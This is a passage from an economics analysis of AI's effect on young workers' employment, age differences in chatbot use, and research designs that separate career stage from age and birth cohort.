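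Swedish payroll registers avoid this problem because they record who joins and leaves each employer every month. Lodefalk and colleagues found a large fall in hires among 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations, and a change in separations about a quarter as large. Workers aged 31–49 were essentially unaffected. This confirms that the decline came through hiring, as it would under either explanation.

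American industry records are harder to interpret, because many people start and leave a job within the same quarter. If Meng and Chen count every hire and separation, hires account for −0.046 of the recent triple difference in employment and separations for −0.191. If they leave out these short jobs, hires account for −0.148 and separations for −0.089. Both pairs add up to −0.237. The remaining +0.059, which includes ageing between bands and differences in how the records define employment, brings the total to −0.178. This remainder has a standard error of 0.069, so the records cannot show whether ageing mattered.

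Meng and Chen also found that the hiring rate of 22- to 24-year-olds in exposed industries rose by about 6% relative to older workers and other industries. This is only weak evidence for a general slowdown, because a shrinking age band raises the hiring rate by itself.

Researchers now disagree less about the first year after ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, adjusted for what was happening at each firm and found that the decline became significant only in 2024. They accept that factors other than AI probably caused at least part of the earlier fall. Researchers still disagree about why hiring of beginners stayed low after that, and whether it fell by more than hiring of experienced people in the same jobs.

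### Checks for band artefacts

Researchers with payroll records or national registers can replace the bands with single years of age. A freeze on hiring newcomers who start at 22 leaves a shortage at age 22 after one year, at ages 22 and 23 after two, and so on, with no shortage at older ages. If employment drops at 22, 23, 24 and 25 within a few months, people who already had jobs must be leaving them, or employers must have stopped hiring at all four ages. Household surveys contain too few young workers in exposed jobs for this check to be reliable.

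The next step is to follow the same cohort along the diagonal. Researchers can take everyone who was 22–25 in November 2022, count how many held exposed jobs then and in June 2026, and compare the change with that of people who were 22–25 in 2016 and 25–29 at the end of 2019. In the invented freeze, the people already employed keep their jobs, so their numbers do not fall. Where many people join an occupation in their mid-twenties, a freeze would also slow the cohort's employment growth, and researchers would need separate counts of hires and separations to tell whether its members lost jobs. They would need a longer follow-up to learn whether the cohort eventually catches up.

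Studies should also divide the number of hires at each age by the number of residents of that age. Dividing by the number of workers instead could hide a fall in hiring when the workforce is shrinking. Using residents also adjusts for changes in the size of birth cohorts, as Hernæs and Kostøl do for employment in some of their series. In a general slowdown, hires in exposed jobs would fall by about the same percentage at 22, 35 and 50. A much larger fall at 22 would mean that employers had cut back on hiring beginners in particular.

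Finally, studies should report several band widths. If only the youngest ages are missing workers, the percentage loss multiplied by the number of ages in the band should stay about the same as the band gets wider. In the one-year freeze, this product is about 100%, or one full age of workers, for bands of three ages (33% × 3), four ages (25% × 4) and nine ages (11% × 9). If the product grows with band width, the loss extends to older ages.

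Meng and Chen's household-survey estimates for July 2025 to September 2026, relative to ages 35–49, are −0.129 at ages 22–25, −0.084 at 26–29 and −0.002 at 30–34. If there are equal numbers of people at each age, multiplying each estimate by the number of ages in its band gives a total decline of about 0.52 for ages 22–25 and 0.85 for ages 22–29, so the decline seems to reach the late twenties. People aged 26–29 in those months were about 22 to 27 when ChatGPT came out. The shortage at ages 26–29 may be left over from the hiring slowdown of 2022 and 2023, or employers may have begun to need fewer workers in their late twenties too. In data by single year of age, a leftover shortage would move up one age each year, while lower demand for workers in their late twenties would stay at those ages.

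## Who uses AI and who gains from it

The employment data are evidence about whether AI hurts young workers. Separate evidence about whether they adapt best comes from surveys of who uses AI, studies of who gains from it, and estimates of who could find new work after losing a job to it.

### Chatbot use by age

AI use in American workplaces is growing so quickly that survey results become outdated within months. *AI Use at Work Rises* (Kemp, 2025) reported that the share of employees who use AI at work rose from 40% to 45% between the second and third quarters of 2025. The share reached 50% by February 2026, according to *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026), and 53% in August, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Gallup, 2026). Gallup counts anyone who uses AI at work at least a few times a year. Daily use doubled over the same period, from 8% to 16%.

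Pew Research Center's *About 1 in 5 U.S. workers now use AI in their job* (2025) reports that 21% of workers said in September 2025 that they did at least some of their work with AI. This is less than half of Gallup's figure for the month before because Pew's question was stricter. Comparisons between age groups are therefore safest within one survey.

*How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives the share of American adults who used chatbots in 2024 and in February 2026. The last three columns of the table measure each group's change in three ways.

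| Age | 2024 | 2026 | Rise in points | Rise as a share of 2024 non-users | Odds of use multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 55% | 66% | 11 | 24% | 1.6 |
| 30–49 | 41% | 61% | 20 | 34% | 2.3 |
| 50–64 | 25% | 42% | 17 | 23% | 2.2 |
| 65 and over | 12% | 23% | 11 | 13% | 2.2 |

People aged 30–49 changed the most on all three measures. They trailed the youngest adults by 14 points in 2024 and by 5 points in 2026, while the gap between the youngest and oldest adults stayed at 43 points.

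The measures disagree about the other groups because of ceiling effects. A group that starts at 55% has less room to rise than one that starts at 12%, so an 11-point rise is not equivalent for the two. The odds of use (users divided by non-users) partly allow for this, and on that measure the youngest group moved least. But the calculation assumes that everyone could eventually become a user, and nobody knows where the ceiling is. If no group could ever exceed 70%, and we counted as non-users only the potential users who had yet to start, the multipliers would be 4.5, 4.8, 2.7 and 2.4, from youngest to oldest. The youngest adults would then have moved almost as fast as people aged 30–49 and much faster than anyone older than that.

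Pew also changed its question, from whether people had ever used a chatbot in 2024 to whether they ever use one in 2026. The 2024 question went only to people who had heard of chatbots. Someone who had tried ChatGPT once and given up might have answered yes to the first question and no to the second. If young people were more likely to have tried it and stopped, the new wording would make the rise in their use look smaller than it was.

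### Use at work

Young American workers are no more likely than those in their thirties and forties to use chatbots for their jobs. In the 2026 survey that Gottfried and colleagues describe, 41% of employed adults under 30 used chatbots for tasks at work, compared with 43% of those aged 30–49, 29% of those aged 50–64 and 18% of those aged 65 and over.

This seems to conflict with Pew Research Center's *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use* (2025), which says that workers under 30 were more likely than older workers to use chatbots for their jobs. But Pew counted everyone aged 30 and over as older, including people near retirement. The same grouping makes the young appear to lead in the late 2024 survey that *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) analysed. Work use was 28.7% among people under 30, compared with a simple average of 26.3%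 across the three older age bands, but people in their thirties and people in their forties both used AI more than those under 30.

Bick and colleagues asked, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" They copied the wording of a 1984 government question about computers so that they could compare the two technologies at a similar stage.

| Age | Used AI for work, 2024 | Used a computer for work, 1984 |
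|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 28.7% | 24.8% |
| 30–39 | 31.0% | 29.5% |
| 40–49 | 30.5% | 24.6% |
| 50–64 | 17.5% | 19.4% |

In Europe, young people use AI much more than the wider population overall, but only slightly more for work. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) reports that 64% of people aged 16–24 in the European Union had used generative AI in the previous three months in 2025, compared with 33% of everyone aged 16–74 and 7% of those aged 65–74. Users could report private, professional or educational purposes. According to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus youth among top AI users as generative tools surge in 2025* (2026), 39.3% of the youngest group had used it for formal education, compared with 9.4% of the wider population, and 15.8% had used it for work, compared with 15.1%.

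The figures for AI use at work understate use among young Europeans with jobs, because many people aged 16–24 are still studying and count as non-users. Homework accounts for much of the 64% figure. Eurostat first asked about AI in 2025, so its data can't yet show how much each age group's use has changed.

### Why a snapshot cannot identify a native generation

People who call a generation "native" to a technology mean that its members have a lasting advantage because they started using it young. This is a claim about a cohort effect, which a single survey cannot separate from an age effect.

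A new technology poses a further problem because people start using it at different times. For example, two age groups could follow exactly the same path, but with the older group starting two years later.

| Year of survey | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger group | 20% | 40% | 60% | 75% | 85% | 90% | 90% |
| Older group | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 75% | 85% |
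| Gap in points | 15 | 30 | 40 | 35 | 25 | 15 | 5 |

A survey in year 3 would find young people three times as likely as older people to use the technology, but four years later the gap would be nearly gone. The gap in year 3 is real, but it exists because older people adopt the technology two years later.

In Pew's surveys, the two older age groups appear to trail the next younger group by about two years. In 2026, 42% of people aged 50–64 used chatbots, about the same as the 41% of people aged 30–49 in 2024. Among people 65 and over, 23% used them in 2026, close to the 25% of those aged 50–64 in 2024. If the age groups differ only by this delay, the gaps will eventually close. If older people level off at a lower rate, some of the gap will last. Two survey waves are too few to tell which will happen. Even a lasting gap at 65 and over might not be a cohort effect, since most people that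 age have retired and have fewer reasons to use AI.

Computer use at work in 1984 and AI use at work in 2024 were both highest among people in their thirties and lowest among those aged 50–64, although the people under 30 in the two surveys were born about forty years apart. This similarity is more likely to come from age or career stage than from anything particular to one generation, which is evidence against the idea that Gen Z is special. Early exposure to computers also did not guarantee early use of AI. The younger members of the 1984 under-30 group were in their late fifties and early sixties by 2024, in the age band that used AI least.

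This evidence is weaker against the claim that people who grow up with AI itself will be better at using it. Researchers cannot test that claim until those people start work.

### Occupations, employers and self-reports

Young and old workers hold different jobs, and AI use differs far more between jobs than between ages. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) pool four surveys of American workers from August 2025 to May 2026 and find that 79% of software developers and 80% of chief executives used AI for work, but only 15% of shelf stockers and 11% of fast-food workers did.

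Differences in the jobs people hold could hide a lead among the young. Suppose that 60% of 40-year-old workers have office jobs, and that 60% of those office workers and 15% of the others use AI. The overall rate for 40-year-olds is then 42%. Suppose also that only 30% of 25-year-old workers have office jobs, but that 80% of those office workers and 25% of the others use AI. Their overall rate is 41.5%, almost the same, even though the young use AI more in both kinds of job. The near tie between Americans under 30 and those aged 30–49 could therefore mean that young workers adopt AI more readily but are less often in jobs where it helps.

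Bick and colleagues compared people who do similar work by showing each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asking which ones they performed, and which of those they regularly used AI for. The task explained about 11% of the variation in whether a worker used AI for it. Adding age, sex, race and education raised this to about 13%, while allowing each person to have their own general tendency to use AI raised it to 44%. Workers doing the same task therefore differ a lot in whether they use AI, mostly for reasons other than age.

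Age can be a poor guide to whether a particular person uses AI even when average use differs considerably between age groups. In *Mind the Gap*, which covers the United States and six European countries, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that workers up to age 45 were 14 percentage points more likely to use AI for their jobs than those aged 46 and over. If the two groups were the same size and average use was 34%, as it was across these countries, the gap would explain only about 2% of the variation between individuals. The difference between people with and without a university degree was larger, at 25 points. Workers whose employers encouraged them to use AI or gave them a tool were also more likely to use it, even after the economists allowed for age, education, occupation, industry and firm size.

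Using AI for some tasks seems to lead people to use it for others. Among AI users in the American survey, those who had already been using it six months earlier applied it to 0.4 more tasks on average. Learning may not be the reason, since keen people probably both start early and use AI widely. Bick and colleagues therefore looked at how popular AI was among everybody else for each worker's other tasks. Workers whose other tasks were ones where AI was popular were more likely to use it for a given task, even compared with people in the same broad occupation. If workers learn the habit of using AI and carry it from task to task, someone who starts late can catch up by using it.

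All these surveys rely on self-reports. People may not recognise AI that is part of other software, such as a suggested sentence in an email, so Bick and colleagues treat their figures as a lower limit. This undercounting could matter more for older workers. In the Pew survey, 61% of adults under 30 used ChatGPT, compared with 37% of those aged 50–64, but use of Copilot, which Microsoft builds into its office software, was 17% in the younger group and 19% in the older one.

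Records from AI companies avoid this problem, but they cover only people who use the product, so they cannot show what share of an age group has adopted AI. They also overrepresent some occupations. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) show that people in computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of conversations on the consumer version of Claude but hold 3.4% of American jobs. This imbalance can distort employment studies. When Yin and Ogut adjusted a Claude-based exposure score to match the actual mix of jobs, its estimated link with employment shrank by 93%. This is a reason for caution about the Claude usage data in the payroll study, although that study used them for a different purpose.

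### Gains from AI by experience

Young people do not clearly report gaining more from AI than older people do. Gottfried and colleagues found little difference between age groups in how people felt chatbots affected their productivity. Among adults under 30, 25% said chatbots helped their creativity and 20% said chatbots hurt it. Among those aged 50–64, the figures were 20% and 7%.

Beginners gain more clearly in studies that measure output. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,179 customer-support agents at a company that gradually introduced an AI assistant, which suggested replies during online chats with customers. By comparing agents who had the assistant with those still waiting for it, they found that it raised the number of problems solved per hour by 14% on average. The gain was 34% for novice and low-skilled agents and close to zero for the most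 experienced and skilled. Agents with two months of experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months of experience and no assistant. The economists suggest that the assistant passed on the methods of the best agents, which those agents already knew.

The company did not assign the assistant at random, so the comparison assumes that the agents who received it first would otherwise have followed the same path as the rest. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2024) report three experiments, covering 4,867 software developers, in which Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company gave an AI coding assistant to developers chosen at random. Those who used the assistant completed about 26% more tasks, with an uncertainty range of about 6% to 46%. Newer and more junior developers were more likely to use it, and they gained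 roughly 27% to 39%, compared with 8% to 13% for more senior developers.

The difference between the groups is less certain than the average gain. If half the developers were junior and half senior, each group's estimate would have a margin of error about 1.4 times as wide as the overall one. The margin for the difference between the groups would be twice as wide as the overall one, or about 40 points either way. By this rough calculation, chance could produce a difference of 20 points. The customer-support result points in the same direction, so chance is less likely to explain both.

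Both studies divide workers by tenure, skill or rank, which are closer to career stage than to age. Neither study shows whether a 50-year-old who has just joined a support team gains as much as a 22-year-old who joined on the same day.

### What random assignment can and cannot separate

Suppose a trial did report results by age. In 2026, a company gives an AI assistant to a random half of its support agents. Among 24-year-olds, agents without it solve 10 problems a day and agents with it solve 13. Among 54-year-olds, the figures are 14 and 15.

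Within each age group, agents were randomly assigned to receive the assistant or not, so the two halves were alike on average in experience, schooling and attitude to technology. Apart from sampling error, the assistant caused the difference between them. The gain is 3 problems a day at age 24 and 1 at age 54. These estimates don't depend on the age, period and cohort slopes of agents' ordinary performance, because those slopes are the same in both halves.

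But the company did not randomly assign age. The 24-year-olds were born in 2002 and the 54-year-olds in 1972, and they probably also differ in job experience. Like the payroll gap, the extra gain of 2 problems a day might therefore come from youth, inexperience or birth cohort.

The APC identity applies to the gains from AI like any other outcome. In this trial the gain falls by two-thirds of a problem for every ten years of age, and this slope of −0.67 is the age slope minus the cohort slope. An age slope of −0.67 with a cohort slope of 0 and an age slope of 0 with a cohort slope of +0.67 per decade of birth both fit the result exactly. Repeating the trial years later could help to choose between them, provided that the AI had not changed too much.

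The 24-year-olds gained three times as much as the 54-year-olds, partly because they started lower, but they still solved fewer problems with the assistant than the 54-year-olds did without it. A trial of people who already have jobs also can't show how AI affects who gets hired. An employer whose beginners become 30% more productive might want more of them, or might decide that fewer are enough.

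### Recovering from a lost job

The last sense of adapting is recovering after losing a job to AI. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) built an index of adaptive capacity, meaning how well the workers in an occupation could cope with having to change jobs. The index combines their savings, how well their skills transfer to other work, how many jobs there are where they live, and their age. It covers 356 occupations, which employ about 96% of American workers.

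Manning and Aguirre found that workers in occupations more exposed to AI tend to have greater adaptive capacity. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-average capacity. Another 6.1 million, about 4% of the workforce, were in highly exposed occupations with low capacity, mainly clerical and administrative ones. These include receptionist jobs, where young workers have also lost ground in the payroll data.

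Having more older workers lowers an occupation's adaptability score. This is reasonable because older people who lose their jobs usually take longer to find another and have fewer years left to benefit from retraining. However, age also affects the score through savings, which tend to be higher among people who have worked for decades. A 58-year-old office manager may be slow to find work but able to live for a year without it, while a 24-year-old clerk may find work quickly because she cannot afford to wait.

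The index assumes that older workers recover less easily, so it cannot be evidence that they do. The Chinese study of digital exclusion had the same problem because it assumed that exclusion rises with age. Like an exposure score, the index is the same for everyone in an occupation, whatever their age. Manning and Aguirre designed it to find occupations where layoffs would do the most harm, and it is useful for that.

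The index also covers only people who have a job. The payroll and Swedish data suggest that young people have suffered mainly because employers hired fewer of them. Someone who has never been hired has no former pay to regain and no work experience to transfer, and would not appear in a study of how quickly laid-off workers recover.

### Do the young adapt best?

Altman's remark that young people are the best at adapting is right about chatbot use in general, where adults under 30 still have a small lead over those aged 30–49 and a large one over people past 50. At work, the lead over those aged 30–49 disappears, at least before allowing for the different jobs that the two groups do. The evidence suggests that beginners gain more from AI, and most beginners are young. If inexperience is the reason, a 35-year-old who has just become a developer should benefit as much as a 22-year-old beginner,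 and both will lose the advantage as they gain experience.

None of the surveys or trials tests his other claim, that people who grow up with a technology are always fluent in it, because even the youngest adults in them were already teenagers when ChatGPT came out.

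## Separating career stage from age

Researchers can study people who start work later in life to tell whether AI affects beginners because they are young or because they are new to the work. This requires knowing when each person started, and fewer sources record start dates than ages.

### Six quantities, three free dimensions

Career stage has identities of its own:

experience = age − age at entry

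entry class = year of observation − experience

Together with the APC identity, these connect six quantities. The table shows them for three software developers in 2026: the former teacher from the earlier example, the colleague who joined on the same day, and a woman of the teacher's age who has written software since she was 22. Experience here means years in software.

| Developer | Year | Age | Birth year | Age at entry | Experience | Entry class |
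|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former teacher | 2026 | 37 | 1989 | 35 | 2 | 2024 |
| Young colleague | 2026 | 24 | 2002 | 22 | 2 | 2024 |
| Veteran | 2026 | 37 | 1989 | 22 | 15 | 2011 |

The year, a person's age and their age at entry determine their birth year, year of entry and years since entry, so these six quantities have only three free dimensions. A table of ages by years covers two of them, and age at entry adds the third only if people start at different ages.

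Heckman and Robb (1985), in *Using Longitudinal Data to Estimate Age, Period and Cohort Effects*, studied this problem in earnings. Their equation contains age, year, birth cohort, experience and schooling. Experience is age minus schooling, and birth cohort is year minus age, so only three of the five can vary freely. The same reasoning applies to the six quantities here. Suppose their slopes are α for age, π for year, γ for birth year, ε for experience, κ for entry class and η for age at entry. Data on all six determine three combinations:

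- One year older, in the same year and with the same age at entry: α − γ + ε − κ
- One year later, at the same age and with the same age at entry: π + γ + κ
- One year later in starting work, at the same age and in the same year: η − ε + κ

A table of ages by years cannot provide the last of these. If entry class and age at entry have no effect of their own, it equals −ε, which gives the researcher the effect of experience. Removing ε from the top line then leaves α − γ, which still combines the effects of being young and being born late. If entry class does matter, its effect stays mixed with that of experience.

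Research on immigrants has the same structure, with arrival in place of a first job. In *Immigrant and Emigrant Earnings*, Borjas distinguishes between immigrants' year of arrival, their years in the United States, and their age. People who arrive in the same year at 25 and at 45 have been in the country equally long, just as the former teacher and her colleague have the same experience.

Slopes alone cannot support claims about combinations, such as the claim that AI mainly hurts beginners who are also young. The six quantities have 21 squares and products, but only three of the quantities can vary independently, and three quantities have only six squares and products. *Cross Section Bias*, a set of lecture notes by Heckman (2023), gives a general theorem from his work with Robb, which implies that the data can determine only six of the 21 coefficients.

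Heckman illustrates the problem with a dispute about scientists' pay. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, the pay gap between new PhDs and experienced workers widened in physics and mathematics. George Johnson and Frank Stafford attributed this to market conditions in those years. Federal grants had increased the supply of new scientists while demand for them fell, and senior pay was rigid, so newcomers bore the loss. Yoram Weiss and Lee Lillard argued instead that pay rose faster with experience for later generations of scientists. Their model left out calendar-year effects, and Heckman shows that a year effect on newcomers can produce exactly the pattern they found. He favours Johnson and Stafford's explanation because evidence from outside the disputed data shows that the gap did not widen in the social sciences.

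### Comparing four groups

Suppose a 2026 survey measures the exposure gap in the share of job-seekers who find work within three months. It covers 27-year-olds and 37-year-olds with either one or five years of experience in their field. All four groups exist because people enter their fields at 22, 26, 32 and 36. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, that each invented explanation would produce.

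| Explanation | Age 27, 1 year | Age 27, 5 years | Age 37, 1 year | Age 37, 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young age or birth cohort | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Inexperience or entry class | −10 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Both, adding up | −15 | −10 | −5 | 0 |
| Being young and inexperienced together | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Employers doubt that older people can learn | 0 | 0 | −10 | 0 |

Most studies compare typical young workers with typical older ones, roughly the leftmost and rightmost groups. Three of the five explanations imply the same values for those groups, −10 and 0, so distinguishing between these explanations requires data on the two middle groups. Of those two, 37-year-old beginners are harder to find in large numbers.

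A single survey year cannot separate the effect of inexperience from that of entry class, just as it cannot separate age from birth cohort. Education could also distort comparisons between people of the same age. Many people who start work at 26 have a second degree, so 27-year-olds with one year of experience may be better educated than those with five. Researchers should compare people with the same qualifications if the survey is large enough.

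### Experience calculated from age

Many economic studies estimate experience because their data do not record it. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) uses potential experience, which is age minus years of schooling minus six. It compares pay in the most and least exposed quarters of American occupations from 2018 to June 2026. Before ChatGPT came out, a year of schooling went with about 7.5% more pay in the most exposed occupations. This return then fell by about 0.55 percentage points relative to the least exposed occupations. The return to a year of experience rose by 0.26 points at three years of experience, did not change at fifteen, and fell by 0.12 points at twenty-five.

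Levy Yeyati and colleagues suggest that AI makes textbook knowledge easier to obtain, which raises the value of judgement learned on the job, while some routines that older workers know become obsolete. The finding fits this account but does not isolate the effect of experience. Among people with 16 years of schooling, potential experience is always age minus 22, so a change in the return to experience is also a change in the return to age. The former teacher would count as having fifteen years of experience, the same as the veteran. Levy Yeyati and colleagues acknowledge that the measure counts time since school, not time spent on the tasks that AI affects. They also warn that if only the strongest young workers have kept exposed jobs, part of the early-career result may come from that selection.

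In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, a Dallas Fed article from February 2026, Davis calculates the experience premium for 205 occupations, meaning the percentage by which experienced workers' wages exceed entry-level wages. The median premium is 40%, with fast-food cooks under 10% and lawyers over 100%. In occupations with no premium, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI exposure was associated with wage growth 0.28 percentage points lower after 2022. The same increase made no clear difference at the median premium, and in occupations near the top of the range it was associated with wage growth 0.2 points higher.

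Davis concludes that the returns to experience are rising in exposed occupations. His evidence is indirect, because he relates an occupation's wage growth to the size of its experience premium and does not track the premium itself. A change in who holds the jobs could also produce this pattern. Suppose a fifth of an occupation's workers are beginners earning $50,000 and the rest earn $100,000, so the average is $90,000. If employers halve the beginners' share, the average rises to $95,000 although nobody has had a raise. In an occupation with no premium, the same change would not affect the average.

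Data on how people enter work reflect career stage more closely than age does. Atkinson and Yamco (2026), in *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, trace the fall in employment mainly to fewer young people moving straight from outside the workforce into jobs. Layoffs and the job-finding rate of the unemployed mattered less. Many of these missing entrants are probably students who would have taken a first job, though some may have worked before. The finding covers only young workers, so it doesn't show whether older newcomers face the same barrier.

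### Seniority from résumés

Some researchers group workers by job rank. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) used LinkedIn résumés from the data company Revelio Labs, covering about 66 million workers at 281,000 American firms. In the May 2026 version, they counted a firm as adopting AI if it had advertised at least one job for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. They were larger than average and employed about 16% of the workers in the sample.

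Junior employment followed the same trend at adopting and other firms until the end of 2022. It then fell at adopting firms, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to other firms. Senior employment at adopting firms kept growing as before. The drop in junior employment came mostly from slower hiring, and juniors also left these firms at a lower rate. Comparing juniors with seniors inside the same firm also gave a drop of about 9%, so a bad year for a whole firm cannot explain it, though a shock that hit only the juniors at these firms could.

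Hosseini and Lichtinger also found that after ChatGPT came out, tasks that AI could speed up became rarer in adopting firms' advertisements for junior jobs but not for senior ones, though the estimate for junior jobs was only marginally significant. This helps to reconcile the losses with the trials in which beginners gained most from AI, because a trial keeps people's tasks the same, whereas an employer can give a beginner's tasks to AI.

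*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) uses the same seniority levels to study firms that adopted GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. The amount of coding in a role and its seniority together predicted where hiring fell, though neither did alone. Junior hiring fell by about 7% more for each standard deviation of extra coding in the role. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) describes conflicting research, in which job advertisements in exposed occupations declined after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for junior than for senior jobs.

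These seniority levels depend partly on age. According to Hosseini and Lichtinger, Revelio calculates one score from a person's job title, firm and industry, another from their work history and a third from their age. It averages the three and sorts the result into seven levels, of which the bottom two count as junior. Suppose each score runs from 1 to 7. The former teacher might get 1 for her job, 4 for her twelve years of earlier work and 4 for her age. Her average of 3 would make her an associate, which counts as senior. Her young colleague, with 1 on all three, would count as junior. This measure can therefore misclassify the people who would help to separate career stage from age.

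Even so, "junior" covers a much larger share of workers than the payroll study's youngest age band. Juniors make up 41% of staff at the average adopting firm and 55% at other firms, while workers aged 22–25 are less than a tenth of the payroll sample. Most juniors are therefore probably over 25. Hosseini and Lichtinger checked that the average experience of juniors had changed in the same way at adopting and other firms, so a shift in the classification is unlikely to have caused the 9% drop. But the score still includes age. Splitting the juniors by age, and ranking jobs by title alone, would show whether the drop extends to beginners over 30.

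### Age, seniority and remote work

The choice between age and seniority may also explain part of the disagreement about remote work. Lambert and Schindler measured the junior share of new hires, using Revelio's seniority levels, and the share of job advertisements that asked for three years of experience or less. Across occupations, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work have a rank correlation of 0.77. A two-standard-deviation increase in either one predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of hires by 2025 when they were entered separately, but only the remote-work estimate held up when both were entered together.

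In payroll data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used age instead of seniority, and the AI estimate did not disappear. The table uses an invented firm to show how both results could be correct, giving the mix of every 100 hires at the start and after two different changes.

| Hires | At the start | Experienced staff replace 10 older beginners | Older beginners replace 10 young ones |
|---|---|---|---|
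| Beginners aged 22–25 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Beginners over 25 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Experienced, aged 22–25 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Experienced, over 25 | 45 | 55 | 45 |
| Junior share by seniority | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Junior share by age | 35% | 35% | 25% |

Remote work could cause something like the change in the middle column, because it makes beginners of any age harder to train and, in Lambert and Schindler's model, costlier to supervise. Young beginners would be among those who lose jobs, so the age measure would capture their part of the loss, while the seniority measure would capture all of it. AI could cause something like the change in the right column if it replaces what people learn at university while older beginners bring judgement from earlier jobs.

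The measure may not explain everything. If Revelio's levels incorporate age, the two measures differ less than their names suggest. All three résumé studies described here also use Revelio, so they differ from the payroll study in data as well as in measure.

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) studies young workers and is an intermediate case. Its estimated decline barely changed after adjusting for the growth of remote work in each occupation, but also adjusting for the level of remote work cut the estimate by a third to a half. A direct test would calculate the junior share by age and by seniority for the same hires, then include both kinds of exposure. Lambert and Schindler's job advertisements are also useful here, because a requirement of three years' experience does not specify an age.

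### Designs that use different starting ages

Better evidence would come from people who, for a known reason, are at an earlier or later career stage than is usual for their age. The table shows what four such comparisons hold equal. All four compare people in the same year.

| Comparison | Equal | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Older and younger beginners | Experience, entry class | Age, birth year, age at entry |
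| People born just before and just after a school cut-off | Age, birth year (almost) | Experience, entry class, age at entry |
| People with and without a delay before their first job | Age, birth year | Experience, entry class, age at entry |
| People with and without a break after their first job | Age, birth year, age at entry, entry class | Experience |

#### Older career changers and young beginners

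A researcher could compare people who started in an exposed occupation in 2026 at ages 35–40 with those who started at 22–25, for instance by the share still in the occupation two years later. Older and younger beginners also differ in less exposed occupations, so the researcher would subtract the difference found there. If AI harms newcomers because they are new, the remaining difference should be close to zero. If younger beginners still do worse after the subtraction, that would point to age or birth cohort.

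This assumes that earlier careers are no more useful in exposed jobs than in others, which is doubtful. A former teacher who joins a software team may be better at explaining a problem to a client than at writing code, and that skill may be worth more once AI writes much of the code.

Selection probably favours the older group, because a 36-year-old with a mortgage will usually change careers only if she expects to succeed. People whom AI discouraged from trying will not appear in the data. One check is to look only at career changers whose previous employer closed, since they had less choice about leaving. Another is to compare the previous pay and education of people who switched before and after November 2022. If those who switch into exposed jobs have become much better qualified, the comparison is no longer fair. Data on applicants would be better, because they include the people employers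 turned down.

#### School cut-off dates

Many school systems admit children by date of birth. Suppose the cut-off is 1 September and most degrees take three years. Someone born on 31 August 2001 would normally graduate in summer 2022, and someone born a day later in summer 2023. They are practically the same age, but the first would typically have started looking for work before ChatGPT came out and the second after.

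The person who graduated earlier would have an extra year of experience in any period. A study should therefore subtract the same difference between people born on either side of an earlier cut-off, such as 2015 and 2016 graduates, observed at the same age. The remainder is the effect of entering work in 2023 instead of 2022, provided that a year of experience is worth as much as it used to be. If AI has changed the value of that year, the remainder includes that change as well as the effect of entering later.

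The comparison also assumes that nothing else about the two sides has changed. The subtraction removes any lasting advantage of being the oldest in a class, but it does not remove any difference caused by the pandemic. The 2022 graduates were in their first year at university when the pandemic began, and the 2023 graduates were in their last year of school.

Parents can hold a child back a year, and well-off parents may do so more often. Students can also stay on for a master's degree when jobs are scarce. Researchers should therefore group people by the year they would be expected to graduate given their birth date, not the year they actually graduated. They can check that the number of births and the parents' education do not jump at the school-entry cut-off, and that there is no effect at an invented cut-off, such as 1 March.

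The main difficulty is sample size. In a country with 60,000 births a year, about 2,300 people are born in the two weeks before the date and about 2,300 in the two weeks after. If 20% of them have exposed jobs, chance alone could produce a difference of about 2.3 percentage points between the two groups, or about 3.3 points once the difference for the earlier pair is subtracted. Even an 18% fall in the share with exposed jobs would be only 3.6 points, and a one-year difference in entry would probably have a much smaller effect. A study would need national registers, a wider range of birth dates and data from several countries.

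#### Military service and parenthood

Compulsory military service delays some people's first jobs. A study could compare men of the same age who did and did not serve, in exposed and less exposed occupations. The comparison is valid only if service affects their position in exposed jobs solely through the delay. Service may also teach technical skills, and armies tend to reject people in poor health, so those who served may do better for reasons other than the delay. Where a country drafts by lottery, comparing men by the number they drew removes the bias from who serves, but not the effect of skills learned in service. Women of the same age who faced no draft provide a check, because their results should not differ between birth years with high and low call-up rates after adjusting for the general trend.

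Having a child before starting work delays entry in the same way, but a break after entry is more informative. Someone who started in 2018 and took two years of leave has six years of experience in 2026, while a colleague from the same entry class who worked throughout has eight. Experience no longer equals the current year minus the year of entry, so a researcher can vary it without changing anything else in the table. Heckman makes the same point about measured experience in general, and adds that a better measure may itself depend on how well someone is doing.

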